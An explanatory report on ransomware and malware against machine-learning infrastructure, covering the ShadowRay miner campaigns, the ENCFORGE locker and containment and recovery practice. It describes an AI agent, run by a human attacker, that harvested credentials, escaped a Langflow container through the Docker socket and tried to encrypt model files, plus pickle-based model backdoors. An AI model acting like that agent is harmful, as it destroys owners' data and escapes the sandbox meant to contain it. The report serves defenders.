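# Ransomware and Malware on Machine-Learning Infrastructure: Containment and Recovery

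## What machine-learning infrastructure consists of and how malware harms it

Machine-learning infrastructure is the computers, storage systems and software that an organisation uses to prepare data, train models and offer them to users. Malware is software written to damage a computer system, spy on it or use it without the owner's permission. Ransomware is malware that makes files unusable, usually by encrypting them, so that its operators can demand money to restore them.

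Hospitals, banks and city governments have dealt with malware for decades, and most of what their defenders learned also applies to a training cluster. The differences come mainly from what the cluster holds. A trained model is a file, or a few hundred files, that may have cost millions of dollars in computing to produce, and anyone with a copy can run it. An organisation that finds malware near such files has to stop the harm, remove the intruder and resume work. It also has to find out which of its models, datasets and keys it can still trust.

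### The path from raw data to user

For example, an insurer training a language model to help its staff handle claims first puts the claim documents into a data store, usually a cloud service that keeps files of any size. Processing workers, which are ordinary servers, read the documents, remove duplicates and personal details, and write a cleaned training set back to the store. The training cluster, a group of machines with graphics processors (GPUs) and a fast network between them, reads that set and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

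About every hour, the cluster writes a checkpoint, a saved state of the run from which training can resume, to checkpoint storage. It usually contains the weights and the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Engineers test the checkpoints and enter the best one in the model registry, which stores the versions approved for service. Serving machines load the approved version and offer it through an inference endpoint, a network service that takes users' inputs and returns the model's outputs. When a clerk asks about a particular policy, the application first searches a vector index, a database that represents documents as lists of numbers so that a program can search them by meaning. It then gives the passages it finds to the model. The insurer's confidential text can therefore leak from the index too.

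Two further parts, the control plane and the secrets store, connect to all the others. The control plane consists of orchestration tools such as Kubernetes and Ray, which start and stop a cluster's machines and containers and grant them rights. A container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. The secrets store keeps credentials, which are the passwords, keys, tokens and certificates that prove an identity to a system, and supplies them to the programs that need them.

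In practice, credentials also turn up outside the secrets store. Hawkins works on X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to attack their own systems, and describes in *Becoming the trainer* what such an attacker finds in a training environment. Some data scientists type passwords directly into the code in their notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. Training machines hold more credentials in environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program. In one of the team's scenarios, they used a data scientist's stolen login to open a notebook and found a readable password for the server that tracks models. With that password, they could download models from the registry without exploiting a software flaw in it.

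### Lockers, stealers, miners and sabotage code

Defenders can sort malware by what it does to the victim. Lockers make files or machines unusable until somebody pays. ENCFORGE, for example, encrypts model files and training data. Stealers copy credentials or documents and send them to the intruder, as Qubitstrike does on servers that run Jupyter, the most common notebook software. Miners use the victim's processors to earn cryptocurrency, and investigators have found them on hundreds of AI clusters. Sabotage code destroys or alters things with no genuine offer to restore them. In 2017, NotPetya showed its victims a ransom demand, but its operators had no working way to decrypt the files.

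One program can have several of these functions. According to Darktrace, a security company, Qubitstrike sends out credentials, installs a miner, plants a key so that its operator can log in again, and spreads to related machines. A responder who finds a miner has learned how the intruder earns money, but not yet much about what else the intruder took.

### ShadowRay

The best-documented case of cryptocurrency miners on AI clusters involves Ray, an open-source framework that spreads a Python program over many machines. Anyscale maintains Ray, and many teams use it to train and serve models. Users submit jobs through an interface that doesn't require authentication, so anyone who can reach it over the network can run code on the cluster.

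In late 2023 researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, arguing that Ray is meant to run submitted code and that users must keep it inside a strictly controlled network. Many vulnerability scanners skip disputed entries, so owners of exposed clusters got no warning, and they had no patch to install. In March 2024 the security vendor Oligo Security reported that intruders had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers, some for at least seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

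*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second wave of attacks, by different intruders, that came to light in November 2025. The intruders submitted a job that listed every live machine in the cluster, and Ray's own scheduler then placed a copy of the malware on each one. They thus needed only the victim's own tools for lateral movement, which means moving from one system to others inside the same organisation. The malware was designed to use about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, and it gave its processes the names of ordinary system services. On one cluster, the miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed GPU use of 0%.

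To get rid of competing miners, the malware's scripts also killed any other process that used more than a quarter of a processor. Training and data-processing jobs use far more than that, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that criminal groups fighting over the same clusters often terminated legitimate work.

The intruders had access to data as well as processors. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that they had taken database credentials with full administrator rights. Some machines held proprietary model files, and one server was connected to a network share with a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets, in effect several years of a company's work. (Lumelsky and Elbaz put its unpacked size at petabytes, which is probably a slip, since it would require compression of more than four thousand to one.) They report only that the intruders could have taken the models, and the owners of those clusters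 would need to know whether they did.

The scale of the attacks is less certain than how they work. Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand in 2024. But that figure includes decoys set up by researchers, and they confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. Nearly all public information about both waves comes from Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks.

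### What makes these systems unusual

Size is the most obvious difference. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 GB. In a common training set-up, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight including the optimizer state, or 980 GB, and a run that keeps fifty checkpoints needs roughly 49 TB. These files sit on shared storage that every machine in the cluster can read and many can write to, so malware on a single worker can reach the files of the whole run. Separate backups are slow and expensive, so operators are always tempted to keep the only good copy on the same storage as everything else.

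Machine-learning systems also concentrate credentials. On the Ray clusters of the first wave, Oligo Security found database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, administrator access to Kubernetes, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Hugging Face tokens would have let an intruder overwrite a company's published models and so reach anyone who downloaded them. Many companies also now serve models through an AI gateway, a server that passes requests from their applications to various models and holds the access rights for all of them. Arribas Lopez (2026), in *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface*, investigated a miner on one such gateway in June 2026. The machine accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet, and it had rights to the company's models on Amazon's Bedrock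 service. A day after the mining began, somebody used a different account's key to try to list and call models and to create a new user. Arribas Lopez could not establish whether the two events were connected, and a responder in that position has to treat both as active threats.

Some model and dataset files can also run code. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, can contain instructions that Python executes when it loads the file, and many teams still save models this way. Some datasets come with loading scripts that run on the processing workers. Hawkins's team replaced a model file in a client's storage with one that opened a connection back to the attacker as soon as a server loaded it. Restoring a model from backup can therefore restore an attacker's access if the malicious code was already in the file when the backup was made.

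Idle time also costs money. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rent of one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that rate, a thousand reserved A100s cost $72,000 to $96,000 a day whether or not they run. Staff know this cost, which adds pressure to restart before anyone has established how the intruder got in.

### Containment, eradication and recovery

That decision goes wrong most easily when people use the word "fixed" for three different states. The standard American reference, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes them. It is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

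Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding. In eradication, responders remove the intruder's means of staying in or returning by deleting the malware, disabling the accounts it used and closing the vulnerabilities it exploited. Recovery means returning systems to normal operation, for example from clean backups, and confirming that they work normally. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery may even require new hardware when the intruder is very skilled and some of the methods used remain unknown.

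ShadowRay shows how much containment, eradication and recovery can differ. An owner contains the second-wave malware by closing the Ray interface to the internet and blocking egress, the traffic that leaves the cluster. Killing the miner would not eradicate the malware, because the intruders had set up a scheduled task that downloaded and ran their script again every 15 minutes, installed services under harmless-looking names and added their own login keys. Removing the intruders' code-hosting accounts helped the victims only briefly. GitLab, a site for hosting code, removed their account on 5 November 2025, and they were back on its competitor GitHub by 10 November. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened a new account within two hours. To eradicate the malware, the owner of each cluster had to find every task, service and key, and then put a firewall or a login in front of Ray,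 since no patch existed. Rebuilding the machines and resuming training from a checkpoint that somebody has examined makes sense only after that.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023) with the FBI and other agencies. Its response checklist begins with identifying the affected systems and isolating them immediately. Isolation means cutting or restricting a system's connections so that an intruder can neither spread nor send data out. CISA advises switching a machine off only if nobody can disconnect it, because doing so erases the evidence in its memory. Switching off a training machine also loses any progress made since the last checkpoint.

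Nelson and colleagues also say that responders should check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, and check the restored systems again before putting them into production. Responders should decide how long each containment measure is meant to last, since an emergency workaround may be tolerable for hours and a better one for two weeks. They should also look for the intruder on machines beyond the known targets, because if they underestimate how far the intrusion has spread, the incident will continue unnoticed on other machines.

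The third revision also drops the 2012 model of response as a cycle of four phases. In 2012, according to Nelson and colleagues, organisations usually finished response and recovery within a day or two; recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new model groups the work under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) that run continuously. Both models are still in use, so two teams with different plans may mean different things by "the containment phase".

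### Guidance written for AI systems

None of this was specific to AI, and in 2025 and 2026 several bodies tried to fill the gap. The most detailed result is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. It adapts each of NIST's functions to AI. Preparation includes an inventory of datasets and model files and a rule about who may push new weights into production. Containment includes switching to a safe earlier snapshot of the model, limiting the rate of requests and revoking leaked keys. Recovery may mean retraining from a trusted baseline and testing the model's behaviour before it returns to service. A chart of responsibilities specifies in advance that an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for it, and lawyers are consulted.

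The framework covers the malware discussed here less thoroughly. It includes infrastructure incidents as one of five domains, but none of its six sample playbooks covers ransomware. Four concern poisoned data or poisoned memory, one concerns prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), and one concerns stolen cloud credentials. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from a non-profit known for its work on web security, focuses even more on applications. It is still useful because it is written for ordinary security staff with no deep knowledge of AI, who are likely to be on duty during an incident. CISA has backed a playbook on how developers, providers and adopters of AI work together during an attack.

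Other sources focus on the hours before anyone understands the problem. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than it needs to. A plan that lists which endpoints can be shut down on their own, and what depends on each, guards against both delay and unnecessary shutdowns.

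NIST has not finished its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing the security risks of AI. A preliminary draft appeared in December 2025 and drew more than 1,400 comments, which NIST (2026) was still working through in April. At a workshop in May, NIST staff proposed one line of work on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, similarly separated out the cases in which AI is the victim or target. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote in an abstract for the workshop, published by NIST (2026), that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their response plans.

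Microsoft holds that most fundamentals of incident response still apply to AI systems, with containment still the priority. Yuri Kramarz, an incident responder at Cisco, thinks AI incidents are a different category of problem, though the examples are mostly models that reveal their training data to users. Microsoft's view seems closer to the truth for malware on servers, since ShadowRay's intruders used familiar methods such as an open interface, scheduled tasks and planted keys. Kramarz's list of evidence to collect is still worth adopting. It includes a snapshot of the production weights taken before any repairs, a record of the model's training data, and the logs of what users asked.

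### Files destroyed and files copied

Malware can harm a model's owner in two ways, and an ordinary backup plan covers only one of them, losing the use of files. This happens when ransomware encrypts the checkpoints or sabotage code deletes them. If there is a clean copy elsewhere, the owner loses only the work done since that copy was made and the days spent restoring it. Without a copy, the owner can retrain the model if they have the data and the money.

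Exfiltration, copying data out of the owner's systems without permission, leaves the original files in place. The endpoint keeps answering and the training run continues, so there may be no outward sign of the theft. Restoring from backup doesn't undo it. A stolen key stops working once the owner revokes it, but the owner has no equivalent way to disable stolen weights. The weights may also expose training data, since, as Kramarz points out, a thief can query a stolen model offline without limit to extract whatever data it has memorised.

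Many ransomware groups copy files before encrypting the originals, then demand payment both to decrypt the files and to keep the stolen copies private. This practice is called double extortion. Restoring quickly limits the disruption from the encryption, but wiping and rebuilding machines can erase the logs that show what left the network, so responders have to save those logs before they start rebuilding.

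## Ransomware that encrypts models and training data

A ransomware operator wants to make files unreadable quickly and then sell the victim a way to restore them. Combining two kinds of encryption makes this possible, and it usually leaves a victim without a backup dependent on a key that only the operator has.

### How a locker encrypts files

Ransomware encrypts the files themselves with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, because it is fast enough for terabytes of data. It often uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in counter mode, which expands a key and a starting value into a long stream of random-looking bytes, S. The ransomware then combines the file P with S by exclusive-or, an operation that cancels itself when repeated. The encrypted file is C = P ⊕ S, and C ⊕ S gives P back, so anyone with the key and the starting value can restore the file.

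The locker creates the AES key on the victim's machine, so the operator has to keep the victim from using it. Operators do this with public-key encryption. Before the attack, the operator generates a pair of keys and puts only the public one into the locker, which can then encrypt the AES key but can't decrypt it. Rhysida, a locker that hit hospitals and other victims in 2023, is a well-documented example. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Method for Decrypting Data Infected with Rhysida Ransomware* that it creates a new AES key and starting value for each file. It encrypts both using RSA, a common public-key method, with a 4,096-bit public key and stores the result at the end of the file.

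The victim then has every encrypted AES key but not the private key, which never left the operator. No computer can try all 2²⁵⁶ possible AES keys, and nobody has published a practical way to work out the private key from an RSA public key of that length.

Victims can occasionally recover their files because the ransomware's programmer made a mistake. Rhysida seeded its random number generator with its start time, a 32-bit value, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible seeds. Kim and colleagues showed how to try them until a file decrypts correctly. Because Rhysida encrypts many files in parallel, they also had to work out which key belonged to which file, and they used the files' modification times to reconstruct the order. South Korea's internet security agency now distributes their recovery tool. Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier case in which Ragnar Locker used the same keystream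 for different files. A victim who still had the original of one file could compare it with the encrypted copy to calculate the keystream, then decrypt other files.

### Why lockers encrypt only part of a large file

Encrypting every byte of a training cluster's storage would take hours. Rhysida completely encrypts files smaller than 1 MiB, but in any file of 4 MiB or more it encrypts only four 1 MiB pieces, at the start of the file and at one quarter, one half and three quarters of its length.

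Suppose a shared volume holds four models of 140 GB each and fifty checkpoints of 980 GB each, about 50 TB in total, stored as 10,000 files of roughly 5 GB. If the ransomware can rewrite 2 GB a second, encrypting everything takes about seven hours. Rhysida's pattern encrypts only 42 GB, less than a thousandth of the data, and takes 21 seconds. Opening and renaming 10,000 files adds time, but even if that made the attack ten times slower, it would finish in under four minutes.

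Encrypting only part of a model file can make it unusable. Many model formats begin with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the software can't load the file without it. An engineer who knows the model's architecture might rebuild the header and fill the other gaps with weights from an older checkpoint. The patched model would need thorough testing, but the repair could be worth trying for an owner with no backup.

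Partial encryption is also harder to detect. Some security tools look for encrypted files by measuring entropy, which is how random a file's bytes look on a scale from 0 to 8 bits per byte. In *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025), Ineza, Jackson and colleagues encrypted increasing shares of files in eleven common formats. The entropy of a typical old-style Excel spreadsheet rose by about 0.35 bits for each additional tenth of the file encrypted. For an MP4 video, which already looks random, it rose by less than 0.004 bits.

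None of the eleven formats was a model format. Still, when a locker encrypts less than a thousandth of a file, a measurement over the whole file will barely change, whatever the format. Ineza and colleagues got better results from detectors that examine small chunks. The encryption patterns they list include those of LockBit, whose versions encrypt only the beginning of a file, and BlackCat, which lets its operators choose among several modes. A storage team may find it easier to watch for a burst of renamed files, since many lockers add their own extension to the name of each file they encrypt.

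### ENCFORGE

ENCFORGE combines these techniques with a target list that includes most of the file formats used in machine learning. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the cloud-security company Sysdig, attributes the ransomware to an operator the company calls JADEPUFFER (*JADEPUFFER evolves*, 20 July 2026). The operator works through an AI agent, a language model that issues commands, reads the results and chooses what to try next.

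The agent got in through Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. Versions before 1.3.0 have a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that lets anyone who can reach the server run Python code on it without logging in. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025, so this server had gone unpatched for more than a year. According to The Hacker News, CISA has since listed two more Langflow flaws, and owners now need at least version 1.9.1.

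Langflow was running in a container, which should have kept the agent away from the rest of the machine. But the container had access to the Docker socket, which Langflow doesn't need. Programs use this socket to control Docker, the software that creates and runs containers. Docker normally runs with full administrator rights on the host machine, so a program that can write to the socket can create a new container with the host's entire disk attached, then read or change anything on it.

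Before using the socket, the agent searched for cloud keys, database passwords and API tokens and tried some of them on internal services. It also tried and failed to download ENCFORGE. It then wrote and revised a series of scripts until it had a way out of the container. Clark says this took 5 minutes 24 seconds, though the timestamps in the same report show 5 minutes 27 seconds. The last script was supposed to copy the locker to the host, run a trial scan, start the encryption and count the locked files.

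Sysdig's researchers obtained the locker from the operator's server and analyzed it. It targets about 180 file types, including PyTorch and TensorFlow checkpoints, the SafeTensors and GGUF formats for model weights, FAISS vector indexes and Parquet training data. Clark's published list names about twenty AI and data science formats, so most of the 180 are presumably more ordinary. The help text is better evidence of the programmer's intent, because its examples of file types to add are LoRA adapters, which are small files that adapt a model to a particular task, and an older format for running models locally.

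ENCFORGE encrypts selected regions of each file with AES-256 in counter mode and encrypts the AES key with a 2,048-bit RSA public key. It first kills processes that have locked its target files, and after encrypting the files it adds ".locked" to their names. If interrupted, it can restart without encrypting the same files twice. It deletes itself when it finishes.

The program contains no code for sending data over a network, so cutting the machine's internet connection wouldn't stop the encryption once it was running. The operator could still steal data by other means, and the agent had already searched for credentials. Clark found no evidence of exfiltration in this session, but an owner in the same position would have to treat every credential the agent could reach as stolen.

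### The same operator's first attack

Less than three weeks earlier, Clark (2026) had described a cruder attack through the same Langflow server in *JADEPUFFER*. In late June the agent used that server to attack a separate production machine, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a service that stores configuration settings for other programs. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items with MySQL's encryption function, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand in a new table. Then it deleted whole databases. Clark's colleague Crystal Morin estimated in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that the extortion took about 30 minutes.

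The agent had created a random key, printed it once and never saved it or encrypted it with a public key. The operator therefore had no key to sell, and Clark concludes that the victim couldn't have recovered the configurations even by paying. But the victim might have been able to recover the key from MySQL's command log, because the agent sent the key to the database inside the encryption command. Most installations leave this log off, but when it is on, it records every command in full and should have included the key.

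Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, judged the operator to be unskilled. His main reasons, quoted by Scholes (2026) in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, were the missing key and a ransom note without the operator's own Bitcoin address. Clark was less certain about the address, which appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation but also belongs to a working wallet. A person was certainly involved. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a human had set up the servers and chosen the victim. The agent also started with the database's administrator password, which it hadn't found on the Langflow server.

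ENCFORGE fixes the mistake with the key. ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, thinks the operator deliberately learned from the first attack. A private key that can decrypt a victim's files now presumably exists, but only the operator has it.

Clark's strongest reason for linking the two attacks is that both ransom notes contain the same email address. Sysdig had published that address before the second attack, so an imitator could have copied it. The link still looks sound because both attacks also came from the same IP address.

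### What the evidence supports

Clark made the general point that one run of ENCFORGE would encrypt all the model variants on a shared disk, but did not report that this had happened. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, described it as an actual event, writing that the ransomware "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass". Many readers of the July coverage probably concluded that ENCFORGE had destroyed a company's models.

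In August, Clark told the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that no models had been accessible from the server and that the attacker "tried to run ransomware on the host". The Hacker News points out that Sysdig disclosed a single session and didn't name any organisation or publish the number of victims or locked files. This evidence shows that the attacker tried to encrypt a machine, but not how much the ransomware encrypted.

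The attempt may have failed altogether. After the download, the agent looked for the locker in the container and didn't find it. Its final script still tried to copy the locker from there to the host, and Clark doesn't explain how the file could have got there in the meantime. The agent had requested "lockd", but Sysdig's researchers found the file on the operator's server as ".lockd", and a request for the name without the dot returned an error.

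The Langflow server was very probably a decoy, a deliberately vulnerable machine that researchers run to watch attackers, though Sysdig doesn't appear to have called it one. Clark said on the podcast that Sysdig had planted text on the server that hid file locations in ordinary sentences, sometimes in rare languages. When the attacker went to those locations, the researchers took this as proof that a language model was reading the text. Clark's first report also mentions a file that the agent saved "inside the jail" and that Sysdig logged as captured. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a fleet of vulnerable Langflow servers that the company set up in March to study a different flaw. The server remained open to the same attack after Sysdig published its first report, which would be odd if it belonged to a customer.

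The database server in the first attack was a different machine, which Clark describes as a third party's production system. Real data seems to have been lost there. ENCFORGE is a working program and an operator has tried to use it, but no organisation is known to have lost a model to it. Defenders should still prepare for it, because owners of exposed Langflow servers can't assume that an attacker would find no models within reach.

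### Whether an encrypted model can be restored

An organisation can replace an encrypted model with a clean copy, which works exactly as the original did. Clark is therefore wrong to claim, as a general rule, that encrypted model files "cannot be restored" while business files can be recovered from a backup. In the same report, Clark recommends keeping offline or unchangeable snapshots of models and acknowledges that a backup returns an organisation to its state when the backup was made.

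If nobody has changed a finished model since its last backup, the owner loses nothing. A training run that copies a checkpoint to separate storage every night could lose almost a day of computing. Clark's figure of $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild a model applies when the owner has no usable copy.

The claim is closer to the truth for organisations that keep everything on one system. If the models, checkpoints and training data are all on a disk that the ransomware can write to, the owner may have to reconstruct the dataset before retraining. A model fine-tuned from a public one is a partial exception, because the owner can download the public model again and has to repeat only the fine-tuning.

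### Stopping a locker that is still running

Responders should first stop writes to the shared storage, from the storage system itself if they can. A locker must write to a file to encrypt it, so making the volume read-only stops every copy of the locker from encrypting files there, including copies on machines that nobody has identified yet. Killing the process on one machine leaves the others running, and an operator who still has access can simply start ENCFORGE again. Serving machines can still read their models from a read-only volume. Training jobs will fail when they next try to save a checkpoint, which is usually acceptable.

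A snapshot records a volume's contents at one moment, and the storage system preserves the old contents of any block that later changes. Responders should next lock the volume's snapshots against deletion, especially those that predate the attack, using an administrator account that the intruder can't have reached. An intruder with stolen cloud credentials may be able to delete snapshots even if the locker itself can't. A new snapshot is also worth taking because it preserves files that the locker hasn't encrypted yet. If making the volume read-only requires approval, responders should take the snapshot while they wait.

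Replication and automatic deletion can destroy the remaining good copies. Replication repeats changes on a second storage system, so when ransomware encrypts and renames a model file, many set-ups will delete the original at the other site and copy the encrypted file there. Training systems also often delete old checkpoints to save space. A rule that keeps the newest fifty may count the encrypted files as new, and if training resumes, the rule will delete an older checkpoint for each new one saved. Responders should suspend replication and automatic deletion until they know which copies are good.

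If the ransomware is still running, its memory may contain the AES key, so responders should pause the process and copy its memory before they kill it. Pausing also stops it from writing, and the copy may serve as evidence. A large GPU server can have 2 TB of memory, which would take about 17 minutes to save at 2 GB a second, so it makes sense to copy the ransomware's memory before the rest.

How much data a captured key can recover depends on how the locker assigns keys. Clark's description of ENCFORGE is inconsistent, since the main text mentions one key per run and a table mentions one per file. A per-run key could decrypt everything, while per-file keys would recover only the files being encrypted at the moment of capture. During an attack, nobody can determine which scheme is in use, and the key can no longer be captured once the process has ended.

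Responders should keep the encrypted files, even if they have good backups of most of them, because researchers may find a flaw in the ransomware months later or police may seize the operator's keys. The files also have to stay exactly as they are. The recovery method for Rhysida, for example, needs their modification times, which careless copying can change. Rhysida also stores each encrypted AES key at the end of the file it encrypted, so deleting or shortening that file destroys the key. Preserving a snapshot of the encrypted volume is often the easiest way to keep the files and their timestamps intact.

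### The same steps on a volume shared by four models

The 50 TB volume from the earlier example shows where these steps help and where they come too late. Suppose the storage system takes a snapshot every six hours, most recently at 06:00, and a locker with Rhysida's pattern starts at 10:00 on one training machine with write access to everything. The locker needs three and a half minutes, including the time to open and rename files.

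Against partial encryption, an engineer who gets an alert and makes the volume read-only at 10:10 saves none of the files. An automatic rule that reacts to the burst of renamed files after one minute would save about seven in ten. If the ransomware had encrypted every byte and needed seven hours, the engineer's response after ten minutes would have saved almost everything. A manual response to partial encryption mostly protects the snapshots and replicas, so these have to be set up beforehand.

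At 10:10, the engineer still has fifty minutes to suspend any replication job that runs on the hour. The four models are probably still available to users, because their serving machines already have the weights in memory. Nobody should restart those machines, since they would then try to load encrypted files. The engineer should also turn off automatic restarts in the cluster's control plane, which may otherwise restart the machines after a minor fault.

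The training run may also have survived, with weights and optimizer state in GPU memory that are newer than any backup. If the software allows it, the engineer can save the next checkpoint to a separate, empty store. Because the cluster is compromised, someone should examine that checkpoint before anyone uses it.

The 06:00 snapshot contains all four models, and none of them has changed since. The training run loses four hours of progress, which costs $12,000 to $16,000 on a thousand A100s at $3 to $4 an hour each. The engineer should copy the affected files out of the snapshot rather than roll back the whole volume. A rollback would also undo whatever the other teams had saved there since 06:00, and on many storage systems it would delete every later snapshot, including the one that preserves the encrypted files.

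## Isolating storage, training clusters and inference endpoints

Making a shared volume read-only removes the write access that ransomware needs to encrypt the files on it. Responders can also cut many other connections. Each cut usually restricts the owner as well as the intruder, so responders need to know what each one stops and what it breaks.

### Degrees of isolation

Blocking egress is the mildest measure. The cluster's machines keep working and can still reach each other, but they can't open connections to the outside. This cuts the intruder's programs off from their operator and closes the ordinary routes for exfiltration. Malware already inside can still encrypt files and spread. Many cloud firewalls also let open connections continue after a rule changes, so an upload that began before the block may carry on until somebody closes the connection.

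Quarantining a machine means cutting all its connections except one that responders use to examine it. On a training cluster, quarantining one machine halts the whole run, because all the machines exchange results after every training step. A run on 512 GPUs typically occupies 64 machines with eight GPUs each, so quarantining one leaves the other 63 waiting. The run then has to restart from a checkpoint, with a spare machine or with one fewer.

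Isolating a network segment separates a group of machines, such as all the serving machines, from the rest. This can help more than cleaning the machines on either side. Suppose that in each round of an attack, every newly compromised training or serving machine infects on average 0.6 more machines in its own group and 0.5 in the other. While the groups are connected, the number of new infections grows by a factor of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 each round. Cutting the link reduces that factor to 0.6, so the number shrinks each round even if no machines have been cleaned.

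In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) works through a similar case for AI agents that infect one another. Isolation combined with limits on what persists in the agents' memory lowers the growth factor from 1.092 to 0.381. Matsuoka chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict any real outbreak.

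Freezing the control plane stops the cluster's management software from starting jobs, creating machines or granting rights. It would have kept the second ShadowRay wave from spreading through Ray's scheduler. But a freeze also stops some repairs. In Kubernetes, each machine can still restart a crashed container, but if a machine fails, nothing moves its containers to another. If the intruder already has administrator rights in the control plane, a freeze ordered through it may not hold. Responders then need another means of control, such as the cloud provider's console or the network switches.

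Shutting everything down stops the most and breaks the most. It ends every job and, as CISA warns, erases the evidence in memory.

Segmentation differs from isolation in that an organisation sets it up before an attack. It divides the network into zones and allows only the connections between them that the work requires. Those zones determine how small a part of the network staff can disconnect during an attack. When intruders attacked Masaryk University in Czechia in July 2026, staff separated some parts of the network and reset selected passwords. Research and student services continued without restriction, according to Metro.cz's *Masarykova univerzita čelila kyberútoku, zjišťuje dopady, klíčové služby fungují*. An organisation with one flat network would have had to choose between disconnecting a single machine and disconnecting the whole network.

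### The European supercomputer shutdowns of May 2020

The largest test so far of closing whole clusters involved academic supercomputers, which are built much like training clusters, with many machines, a fast network, shared storage and a scheduler that assigns jobs. On 11 May 2020 the operators of ARCHER, the main academic supercomputer in the United Kingdom, closed it to users after an attack on its login nodes, the machines users connect through. Five German supercomputers went offline the same day. The BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining* reported at least a dozen closures across Europe.

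The intruders used researchers' stolen logins to move from one supercomputing centre to the next. Duo's *stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks* quotes the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich, which traced its intrusion to two weaknesses. Some outside users had no passphrase on their SSH keys, which are files that log a user in to a remote machine. A software flaw then let an ordinary user become an administrator.

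Several of the machines kept running jobs during these events, which people usually call shutdowns. ARCHER's operators disabled logins and accepted no new jobs, but jobs already running or queued went ahead, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020). LRZ's computers were still running jobs on 1 June, about two weeks after staff had cut them off from the network. The centre's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, explained in LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) that users couldn't fetch their results. The operators of Isambard, a British regional machine, took it offline although they found no evidence that anyone had got in. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that it "continued to churn through jobs" until staff removed the last ones to install patches.

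Some centres closed as a precaution. Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre blocked logins to two clusters while details from abroad were scarce, and installed the latest system updates in the meantime (Engström, 2020, *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad*). HZDR, a research centre in Dresden, closed SSH access to its affected systems at noon on 15 May and announced in the same notice that the closure would last until 22 May, so users could plan around it (HZDR, 2020, *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys*).

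The most detailed public timeline comes from the University of Bath, where the mathematician James Davenport directed the response. Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 400 users and no incident plan of its own. According to *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), the cluster's administrator reported at 18:04 on 12 May that there was no sign of an intruder with full control, but recommended stopping outgoing access. Davenport authorised this three minutes later. Balena stayed up while the team examined it. At 14:40 the next day the administrator concluded intruders had compromised the machine. The IT security manager agreed at 15:07, and by 15:27 the team had told users it was offline.

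The team closed Balena in under an hour but took nine days to reopen it. They first tried to rebuild it with a newer version of its operating system, but had trouble with the file system, which came from a different vendor. On 20 May they decided to reopen with an updated copy of the old version, though they still didn't know which flaw had given the intruders administrator rights and couldn't be sure they had fixed it.

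ARCHER reopened after ten days, with new passwords and keys. LRZ planned to reopen in June, but only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., so staff could watch the system closely. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) brought its two machines back in mid-June, a month after closing them, and at first allowed no SSH keys. KIT (2020) acknowledged that this broke the automated workflows many research groups depended on.

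All these centres had to act without knowing what the intruders wanted. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, which connects research computers, reported cryptocurrency mining. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), the University of Edinburgh, which hosts ARCHER, said reports of mining there were incorrect. Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage.

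### Fugaku and Lengau in 2026

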